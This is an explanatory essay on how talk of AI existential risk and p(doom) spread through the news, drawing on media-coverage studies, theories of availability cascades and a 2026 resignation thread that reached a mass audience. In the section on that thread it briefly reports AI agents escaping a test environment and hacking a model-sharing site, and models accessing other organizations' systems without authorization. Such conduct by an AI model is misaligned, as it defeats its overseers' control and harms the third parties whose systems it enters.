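Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, quotes the journalist Andy Martin, who described the change in the meaning of "existential" in *The Independent* in January 2022: "We've gone from nervous breakdown to social collapse." The change was well under way by then, as journalists had long written of existential threats to a country or a company, and Dictionary.com had chosen "existential" as its word of the year for 2019, citing debate about climate change, gun violence and democracy.

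Readers used to that sense would naturally take "existential risk" to mean a threat to survival, and the second half of Bostrom's definition, lost potential, dropped out. People applied the terms loosely in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". The BBC's summary of the center's concerns, which Nerlich reproduces, listed chemical weapons, misinformation, oppressive surveillance by a few powerful regimes, and people growing dependent on machines. People would survive most of these, so they fit Bostrom's wider category better than they fit "extinction".

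Three years later, writers were treating existential risk, or x-risk, as another term for extinction. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defined x-risk as the chance that AI will "somehow kill us all". Gowers also used "x-risk" for extinction by AI, but told his readers he was narrowing the term. The wider meaning also confuses people when it is spelled out. *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) mocked an AI researcher for the phrase in its title, asking what could be similarly bad. Bostrom had tried to answer that question with his crunches and whimpers.

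### Nerlich's search of the news

On 8 June 2023, nine days after the extinction statement, Brigitte Nerlich, who studies science and language at the University of Nottingham, searched the news archive Nexis for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found over 2,000 English-language news articles since 2005, with a clear increase from about 2017. She suggested that advances in machine learning and growing ethical concern about algorithms had caused the increase.

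Because 2,000 articles were too many to survey for a blog post, she narrowed the search to British newspapers and got about 200. The first was an excited *Daily Telegraph* piece from October 2007 about a television series on future science, with Bostrom among the guests. Its headline included the words "the power of the gods". More papers used the phrase in 2012, when Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which some tabloids called a center for Terminator studies. Elon Musk's name appeared often from 2015, and Geoffrey Hinton's followed in 2023, after Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to warn about them. The last headline was about a British summit to rein in "'existential' AI risk".

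About 200 articles in 16 years is roughly a dozen a year across all British newspapers, so the phrase was rare for most of the period. The search could not show whether the phrase's share of the news grew, because Nerlich did not adjust for the size of the archive or the surge in articles about AI. It missed articles that warned of "extinction" or an "existential threat" without using her exact phrase. It would also have included articles that ridiculed the idea, or that mentioned AI in one paragraph and an existential risk to the euro in another. It did not separate articles that used the phrase in Bostrom's sense from those that simply meant extinction.

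It also ends just as coverage was surging. No comparable count running to 2025 or 2026 seems to exist, so the size of any later increase is unknown. The nearest later figure is for academic publications. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases in September 2024 for AI together with existential or catastrophic risk or human extinction, and for uncontrollable or "rogue" AI. They found 188 distinct publications and judged 81 relevant enough to review, a small literature compared with the amount of public debate.

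### The career of p(doom)

The earliest known use of "p(doom)", meaning the probability of doom, is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Tim Tyler, a programmer skeptical of such predictions, asked why people had overestimated it so consistently. He meant the end of the world from any cause, and he suspected that some forecasters wanted attention. AI researchers and their friends later took up the expression as a dark joke that paired statistical notation with a comic-book word, and it came to mean doom by AI.

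The p(doom) joke reached general readers in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described a "morbid question" going round the technology industry. The next surge came in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning and a senior colleague backed him. Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about p(doom) were rising, and a month later Harford (2026) found the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. Journalists had announced the term's arrival twice in under three years, which is a reason not to rely on their impressions to date a word's spread.

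Besides leaving the outcome and the date open, people who quote a p(doom) often leave out a condition. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, pointed out that some mean the chance that we die soon after superintelligence arrives, supposing that it does. That is a conditional probability, and leaving out the condition can change the figure greatly. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 and thinks it would then kill everyone with a probability of 50%. Ignoring other routes to extinction, the overall chance is

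0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10.

This person could honestly report a p(doom) of 50% or of 10%.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, published separate estimates in 2023. He put the chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in that time at 46%. The first is roughly an estimate of extinction risk and the second of existential risk. *The Independent*'s headline that week put the chance of "doom" at 50%. Dates also change when estimates are repeated. Shendruk quoted the Anthropic estimate of over 10% "within the next decade" and then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

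Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points to another change of meaning. People inside a lab may use "a 10% chance of extinction" as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but outsiders hear a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had said there was a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

### The bomb, the pandemic and the climate

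People who warn about AI have often compared it to dangers the public already knows. The 2023 statement listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues recount. These comparisons suggest both what to fear and what governments should do about it.

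Nuclear weapons supplied the most vivid language. Musk tweeted in 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bostrom compared humans facing an explosion of machine intelligence to "small children playing with a bomb". The comparison helps explain how rivals race each other and how experts can build something they don't fully understand, as Castle Bravo's designers did. It also offers a precedent for checking the risk first, because physicists considered before the first atomic test whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as the first man-made existential risk, even though ignition later proved physically impossible. But by 1954 everyone knew that bombs destroyed cities, and physicists could measure the blast, whereas no superintelligence exists to test. Bombs also have no aims of their own and few everyday uses, so a policy that suits them may suit AI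 badly.

Pandemics are a better model for harm that copies itself and crosses borders. Nigel Shadbolt, a British computer scientist, observed in 2015 that Ebola and HIV do terrible damage without thinking, and that simple programs running at large scale might too. The comparison can also limit alarm. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a founder of the Cambridge center, wrote in June 2023 that AI posed a "pandemic-scale threat" but would not end humanity. The comparison misleads about probability, though, because there are many past outbreaks to study but no past AI takeovers. In RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, the researcher Fan Yang argued from pandemics and nuclear war that the harm falls mostly on people who are already disadvantaged, which talk of everyone dying together hides.

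Climate change has been a competing fear at least as often as a model for thinking about AI. Gowers wrote that until recently it had been his "anxiety of choice", and Nerlich describes a 2023 cartoon in which a man in a pub takes consolation that death by AI would let us stop worrying about the climate. The comparison is a poor guide to evidence, because climate scientists can check their models against more than a century of temperature records, while the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed often relied, in their judgment, on speculative calculations. It is more helpful for understanding the politics, because in both cases companies profit from an activity whose risks fall on everyone, and no country wants to hold back alone. Tsimerman has hopes for mathematics, but he thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more.

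## What studies of news coverage find

Researchers disagree about whether journalists frighten the public about AI or advertise it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied talk about technology for two decades, argues that the press spreads panic. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she cites *Time* magazine's June 2023 cover, which announced "The End of Humanity", and a headline about robots rising up "like the Terminator". Rasmus Kleis Nielsen wrote *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. He thinks instead that companies lead the coverage and that reporters often accept their claims at face value.

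Weiss-Blatt traces most extinction warnings to two overlapping movements: the rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning, and the effective altruists, who try to direct charity to where it does the most good. She also objects that reporters who quote the warnings seldom mention either movement or the billionaires who fund them. Testing this complaint would require checking how many of the articles that quote a warning identify the speaker's backers, because a count of alarming headlines doesn't include that information.

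A research group at Rutgers University supports her on the tone of the coverage. In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) used language software to classify the topics and emotions of nearly 70,000 headlines, and found persistent "fear-laden language". An earlier version, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), reports a final sample of 67,091 headlines from Google News, dated November 2020 to February 2024. It calls the level of negativity "unreasonable", which is a judgment about AI as well as the headlines. It also compares AI to a mathematics textbook, harmless unless misused. A researcher who thought AI more dangerous might find the same headlines reasonable.

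The Rutgers group argues that frightening headlines can do harm even if they are rare, comparing them to a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice, which is enough to kill despite its small volume. Some headlines may have that effect, but only a study of readers could show it.

Nielsen relies on older studies. In 2018, a team at his institute found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found very few critical voices in the established press. Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 published studies and found that most of them reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

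Nielsen and Weiss-Blatt disagree partly because they cover different periods. Most of Nielsen's evidence comes from before the boom in generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), as he acknowledges, while Weiss-Blatt writes mainly about 2023. Both also draw on a study by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins of 671 British headlines from January to May 2023. Weiss-Blatt reports that only 13% of these headlines concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other 87% were not necessarily alarming, since a headline can also be neutral. Nielsen quotes the study's description of headlines swinging between promise and danger, and concedes that this is closer to Weiss-Blatt's view.

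### Before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) provides the best evidence of a change in tone. The researchers collected 5,846 articles published within six months before or after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian. Software labeled the kinds of situation described in each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The word "warn", for example, signals a warning, which has a speaker and a topic. The researchers picked out 19 kinds of situation connected with danger, including warnings, risks, weapons and theft.

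The share of articles with at least one danger word rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Articles also mentioned AI more often, an average of 11.8 times, up from 8.8. Longer discussions have more chances to include a danger word, which may explain part of the increase. But danger also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all the situations the software labeled, and article length does not explain that.

An article can contain a danger word without being alarmist, as in a story about police using AI to catch thieves. Two of the researchers therefore independently judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a defense against it or neither in 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. One found AI to be the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. They agreed on more than three-quarters of the sentences. Much of the rise came from specific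 abuses such as fraud, but vague threats also roughly doubled. These percentages cover only sentences the software had already picked out for danger, so they do not show that two-thirds of AI news was frightening.

For general news readers, the volume of coverage mattered more than its tone. The sample contained 132 articles a month before the release of ChatGPT and 842 a month after it. Based on the shares above, about 50 articles a month used danger language before the release and about 377 did after it. Most of that increase would have happened even if the tone had stayed the same. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages, so the true growth could be somewhat smaller.

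The researchers also found evidence for Nielsen's side. References to people in charge, such as chief executives and heads of government, made up a larger share of the language after ChatGPT's release. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, strengthened industry's influence over the coverage.

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) studied 1,682 headlines from the same twelve months, taken from ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. After ChatGPT's release, the positive share of headlines fell by about a quarter and the negative share rose by more than half. Positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones, as they had before the release, so the result fits both sides of the dispute.

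The two researchers distrusted simple labels of positive and negative because headlines such as "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?", from the *New York Times*, are hard to classify. They built an "AI anxiety" index that combines nine features of a headline. One was whether the GPT-4o model answered yes to any of four questions, such as whether the headline presents AI as able to escape human control. After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 61% in regional papers and fell by 7% in national ones. Regional papers that had seldom covered AI before tended to show the larger increases. But the index also rises with pronouns, easy wording and the future tense, which the researchers regard as marks of clickbait, so a cheerful headline about how AI will change your holidays would gain points for anxiety. Some of the regional papers also supplied few headlines, which makes their percentages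 unstable.

### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

None of these figures isolates extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest study that does, and it covers 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers gathered 42,853 English-language articles that mentioned AI or a related term. GPT-4o picked out those that described effects of AI, summarized each negative effect in a sentence and assigned it to a category. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles, and an article could count in several categories.

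| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks (jobs, deception, politics) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks (overreliance, loss of creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks (abuse, hate, violent material) | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Existential risk, defined here as human extinction or the collapse of civilization, ranked fifth among the six categories of harm that GPT-4o recognized well enough for the researchers to trust. When the researchers counted individual harms across all twelve of their categories, it ranked ninth, with 3.5% of the total.

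The 7.2% is a share of only the articles that report some harm, so it leaves out articles that only praise a product or report a company's profits. The articles counted in the 7.2% make up about 2.8% of all those collected. Ryazanov and colleagues found that about 1.9% of their articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human tasks as well as people. That share was almost the same before and after ChatGPT's release, but the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100. So through 2024 existential risk was a small share of AI coverage, but a reader could still have come across it far more often than before. Nerlich's archive search can't be used to calculate such a share.

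The 7.2% figure is probably a little too high. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of the harms by hand, and GPT-4o found 95% of those they called existential. But they judged that a quarter of the harms it labeled existential belonged in other categories. In that sample, the model would have counted about 48 existential harms, compared with the researchers' 38.

The instructions to GPT-4o, as printed in the paper, also contain a mistake. They define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, which is the wording of the ethics category. The model still found nearly all the existential cases, so either it relied on the category's name or the mistake is only in the printed copy.

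### How a codebook produces the answer

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. It uses a different codebook (the list of categories and rules that coders follow). The researchers took seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 56 earlier classifications, and none of the seven is existential risk. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' labels well on a test sample of 300 harms.

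Suppose a newspaper prints this invented headline, over an article that adds nothing to it:

> Chatbot maker launches new model and warns AI could wipe out humanity

An article warning that AI could destroy humanity would count under existential risks in the 27-country study. In the six-country study, it would count under "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which also covers a medical program that misreads scans, a system whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems that might have feelings. This broader category appeared in 20% of the American articles. Treating that figure as the share of stories about AI destroying humanity would give three times the 6.7% that the 27-country study reports for existential risk in North America.

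Coders in the 2018 British study would have classified the headline differently again, because they asked whether an article was tied to an industry product or announcement, and this one is. The article would therefore support both Nielsen's claim that industry leads the coverage and Weiss-Blatt's claim that the press spreads fear. These claims are compatible because a story prompted by industry can also be frightening. A company can even gain from a warning that makes its product sound powerful.

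João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined coverage of AI in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the newspapers presented AI as unavoidable but its outcome as open, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães nevertheless thinks that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. He argues that they could have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to how AI is developed and introduced. Sorting articles into hopeful and fearful would not reveal the assumption that AI is inevitable, because articles of either kind can make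 it.

Several studies use only headlines, which are easier to collect and which many people read without opening the article. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* notes in its literature review that articles often temper or contradict the bold claims in their headlines. A study of headlines will therefore tend to find more alarm than a study of full articles from the same newspaper.

### Left and right, and one country and another

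In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental harm more often, in 2.4% of these articles compared with 0.7% for right-leaning outlets. Allaham and colleagues took the political ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. They also found that outlets at both ends of the scale reported more risks than outlets rated least biased.

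The six-country study compares American outlets in more detail.

| Share of articles about harms, U.S. outlets | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but their codebook put different kinds of complaint in that category. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives or that an image generator had drawn America's founders as people of color. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of color and on a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. Coverage of safety failures also differed, with the left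 writing about chatbots with weak safeguards and the right about catastrophe and loss of control. The researchers drew these contrasts from examples and did not count how often each kind of story appeared.

Coverage also differed by region and country. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of European articles about harms, about the same share of Middle Eastern ones, and 6.7% of North American ones. The share was lowest in Africa. In the six-country study, 45% of South African articles dealt with socioeconomic and environmental harms, compared with 25% of Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people was the most common harm in British articles, at 38%, but came second to socioeconomic harms in the United States, at 31%.

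Some of these groups are too small to support firm conclusions. The highest figure for existential risk in the 27-country study is 23.1%, for right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand. The same group's share for societal risks is 61.5%. These percentages match three and eight articles out of 13, so the group may contain only 13 articles. The South African figures in the six-country study come from 206 articles, nearly three-quarters of them from one news site. Both studies also exclude articles in other languages and most paywalled articles, so they describe the free English-language news available in each country, which is a small part of the press in Japan or Germany.

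### Coverage since 2024, and its readers

The data in the two largest studies of harms end in October 2024, and those in the comparison around ChatGPT end in May 2023. The studies are good evidence that existential risk was a minor theme during the first wave of warnings, but they do not measure its share of coverage in 2026. The news has changed a great deal since then, most recently after the Anthropic resignation of September 2026. That share may have risen sharply, or it may have stayed small while total coverage grew.

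The vocabulary may have changed too. Weiss-Blatt wrote that people who warn about AI had switched from talking about "human extinction" to talking about national security and catastrophic misuse. If she is right, counts of the old words would fall even if the warnings were as frequent as ever.

*Riding AI to Utopia or Dystopia?*, published in May 2026, analyzes the sentiment and topics of headlines about education, health care, robotics and careers. It appeared too early to cover that autumn. To learn whether coverage has become more alarming since 2024, researchers would need to apply the codebook from an earlier study to new articles from the same outlets.

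All these studies measure what news organizations published, and they count every article equally, however many people read it. Weiss-Blatt offers some evidence about audiences. She cites a *Guardian* journalist who reported that an article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as one on the best, and an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" that was the most read story on the *Financial Times* site on the day it appeared. These are a few successful pieces that their own writers mentioned, and clicks do not show belief, since people may open a story about killer robots because they find it ridiculous. Weiss-Blatt also thinks such stories draw attention away from present harms, a claim about readers that researchers have tested by experiment.

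People do not always adopt the tone of the news. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite a 2023 Latin American index in which 42% of online news about AI was optimistic and 13% pessimistic, while on social media 23% was optimistic and 31% pessimistic. The news was therefore a poor guide to the mood on social media. However, people who post about AI are not typical of the public, and some may have been reacting against the optimistic coverage.

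## How warnings of extinction reached a mass audience

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Five days later his post had 169 million views. People more eminent than Coxon had given similar warnings since 2023 but had reached far fewer people online, so his standing in the field can't explain his post's wider reach.

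### The earlier warnings

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away but had changed his mind. Newspapers around the world reported the interview, but politicians did little in direct response. Lichtenberg (2026) suggests in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the timing was wrong, because ChatGPT was five months old and most people were still amazed by it.

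The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May, which called on the world to prioritize reducing the risk of extinction from AI. More than 350 researchers and executives signed at first, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence gave no cause, date or remedy, so people who disagreed on all three could sign it. About a week later Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement appeared, so it was not the only cause of the summit.

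Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team researching how to control superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Two months later, five American senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research, but Congress passed no law.

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter received roughly a million views and 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours but drew no notable political response. Sharma's warning was vaguer than Leike's because it described AI as one of several connected crises.

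On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, give nearly 1,400, probably because people kept signing. In August the White House met the companies about a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models, but that scheme came from a June executive order that predated the letter.

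Lichtenberg writes that no earlier episode drew a political response as immediate and bipartisan as Coxon's. But his comparison omits the 2023 statement, and the international summit that followed it was a larger result than anything a legislature produced in the weeks after Coxon resigned.

### The September thread

AI accidents were already news that summer. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had accessed three organizations' systems without authorization. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies paused some of their testing.

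Several politicians had acted before anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules. Violators could face 20 years in prison, according to *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026). The next day, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the British AI minister whether companies' voluntary promises were still enough. The minister, Narayan, told Parliament on 7 September that AI agents had acted in ways their operators had not anticipated (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in Britain. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo,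 2026) described both bills about eight hours before Coxon posted.

Coxon published his seven posts in the early evening of 8 September, California time. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives said so in private but used milder words with the press. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but thought they had to win the race because otherwise less careful companies would. He thought the summer's incidents had made an agreement between American companies more likely, and that safety might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

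Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in the posts' X identification numbers. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track to control superintelligence. Gold and colleagues reported his estimate as under 10%, but the direct quotation in Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) confirms that he wrote ">10%". In a follow-up post, he pointed out that Anthropic's own risk report gave present systems little chance of taking power. Two of his colleagues, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon.

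The thread passed 100 million views overnight. Huamani wrote that it had reached 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can view a thread several times. By 13 September it had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

Critics attacked Coxon's credentials. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, and others said about six weeks. He had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on safety.

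### From Congress to the White House, and to December

By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for action. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted an existing bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch", and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned to spend some of that time on a bill about data centers, which house the computers that run AI.

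President Trump said he had no concerns about human extinction and called the danger a "hoax". But more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

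In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September. They asked him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said the bill was not the right approach. On 28 September, Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the government in the House of Lords, restated its policy that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it.

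Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 29 September Trump, Amodei, Elon Musk and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it.

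Attention lasted through the end of November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that a Welsh MP would open the debate, ten weeks after the thread. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" because it might soon improve itself without human direction. He promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. At his request, the government's AI Security Institute published a letter warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute's directors called themselves "highly uncertain". Burnham also said that AI tools had helped hackers attack Britain's welfare department, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*.

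On the same day, Amodei proposed letting the government block the training or release of a model, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. In early December, Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and again asked for a ban. View counts cover only the first days after the resignation, and politicians' later actions are a poor measure of how many other people were still thinking about it. Pollsters also asked the public about human survival that autumn.

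### Two theories of how alarm spreads

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what they called an availability cascade. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, so a vivid claim can make a danger seem more likely. Some people start talking about it, and others who know little about the subject take the talk as evidence. Still others join in, or keep their doubts to themselves, because they don't want to seem foolish or callous. This makes the danger even easier to imagine, so more people talk about it. Politicians then come under pressure from people who believe in the danger largely because others do.

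Economists have a simple model of the part in which people learn from others. Suppose people decide in turn whether a danger is real, and real and unreal are equally likely at the start. Each person has a private clue that is right two times in three, and hears what earlier people concluded but not what their clues were. If the first two people say the danger is real, the third should agree even if their own clue points the other way. With two clues for the danger and one against it, the probability that it is real is

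(2/3)² × (1/3) / [(2/3)² × (1/3) + (1/3)² × (2/3)] = 2/3.

Everyone after the third person is in the same position as the third. A million people end up agreeing, but their agreement provides no more evidence than the first two clues.

A cascade can spread a true claim as well as a false one. In this model, the first two people both get the right clue with probability 4/9 and both get the wrong clue with probability 1/9. If they disagree, the process effectively starts over. The crowd therefore ends up right 80% of the time, but it is just as large when it is wrong. By the same reasoning, the 169 million views are not evidence for or against what Coxon said.

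Hubinger and his colleagues had knowledge of their own and were not copying strangers. But they work in one company and read many of the same documents, so their statements count for less than the same number of independent opinions would. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a "preference cascade", in which people reveal a hidden belief after seeing others do so. If he is right, the replies are good evidence that insiders were sincere, though sincerity does not show that they are right about extinction.

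In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader framework, the social amplification of risk, to explain why some accidents that hurt few people have enormous consequences while some deadly hazards get little notice. Scientists, companies, journalists, campaigners and officials each pass on a version of an event, choosing what to include and what it means. Any of them can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The public's reaction then has effects of its own, such as new rules, lost sales or distrust of a whole industry. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it changed the nuclear industry far beyond the state.

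OpenAI called the Hugging Face hack a "warning shot", which invited people to treat it as a sign of worse to come. Committees and ministers took it up, and Coxon cited the summer's incidents in his thread. Trump, by contrast, called the danger a hoax.

The framework's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome. If the public had ignored the hack, a researcher could have said that officials and journalists had played it down. The word "amplification" also implies that the original signal was the right size. Engineers can estimate the harm from a damaged reactor and compare it with the public reaction, but there is no such estimate for superintelligence.

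### Why Coxon's warning spread

In February 2026, the month Sharma resigned, an AI investor posted an essay called "Something Big Is Happening" on X, about the progress of AI. It drew well over 100 million views, according to Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*. Unlike Sharma, the investor was not resigning.

| Warning | Did senior insiders back it? | Was most of the public against data centers? | Had the summer's incidents happened? | Views on X |
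|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Partly | No | No | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | No | Just turning | No | about 1 million |
| "Something Big Is Happening", February 2026 | No | Just turning | No | over 100 million |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | no comparable count |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 169 million |

The blogger paddo argues that the thread spread because insiders confirmed it. If so, warnings that senior colleagues endorse should spread much further than others. Coxon's and Sharma's warnings fit this prediction. Leike's is harder to reconcile with it, because Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had more to do. The July letter fits even less well, since everyone who signed it was an insider, yet it drew far less attention. Perhaps insiders have to confirm that people could die, and a request for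 "pacing" is too mild. Most of the thread's views came after Hubinger's early reply, as the theory requires, but nobody knows how far the thread would have spread without it.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centers. Residents complain about their electricity bills and about the buildings, and polls in February and March 2026 showed opinion turning against new data centers. By September, 64% in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. In two other polls, opposition to a data center nearby had reached 71% or more, higher than opposition to a nuclear plant. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had welcomed the industry and then moved to restrict it.

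On this view, warnings should have failed before the spring of 2026 and succeeded after it. Leike's and Coxon's fit, but the investor's essay succeeded before that spring, and the July letter came after it and had little effect. The backlash explains the politics better than it explains the view count. Legislators in both parties already had constituents who were angry with the industry, so they could safely speak against it. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers in November. They may have been voting about electricity bills, though, so the results don't show what they thought about extinction.

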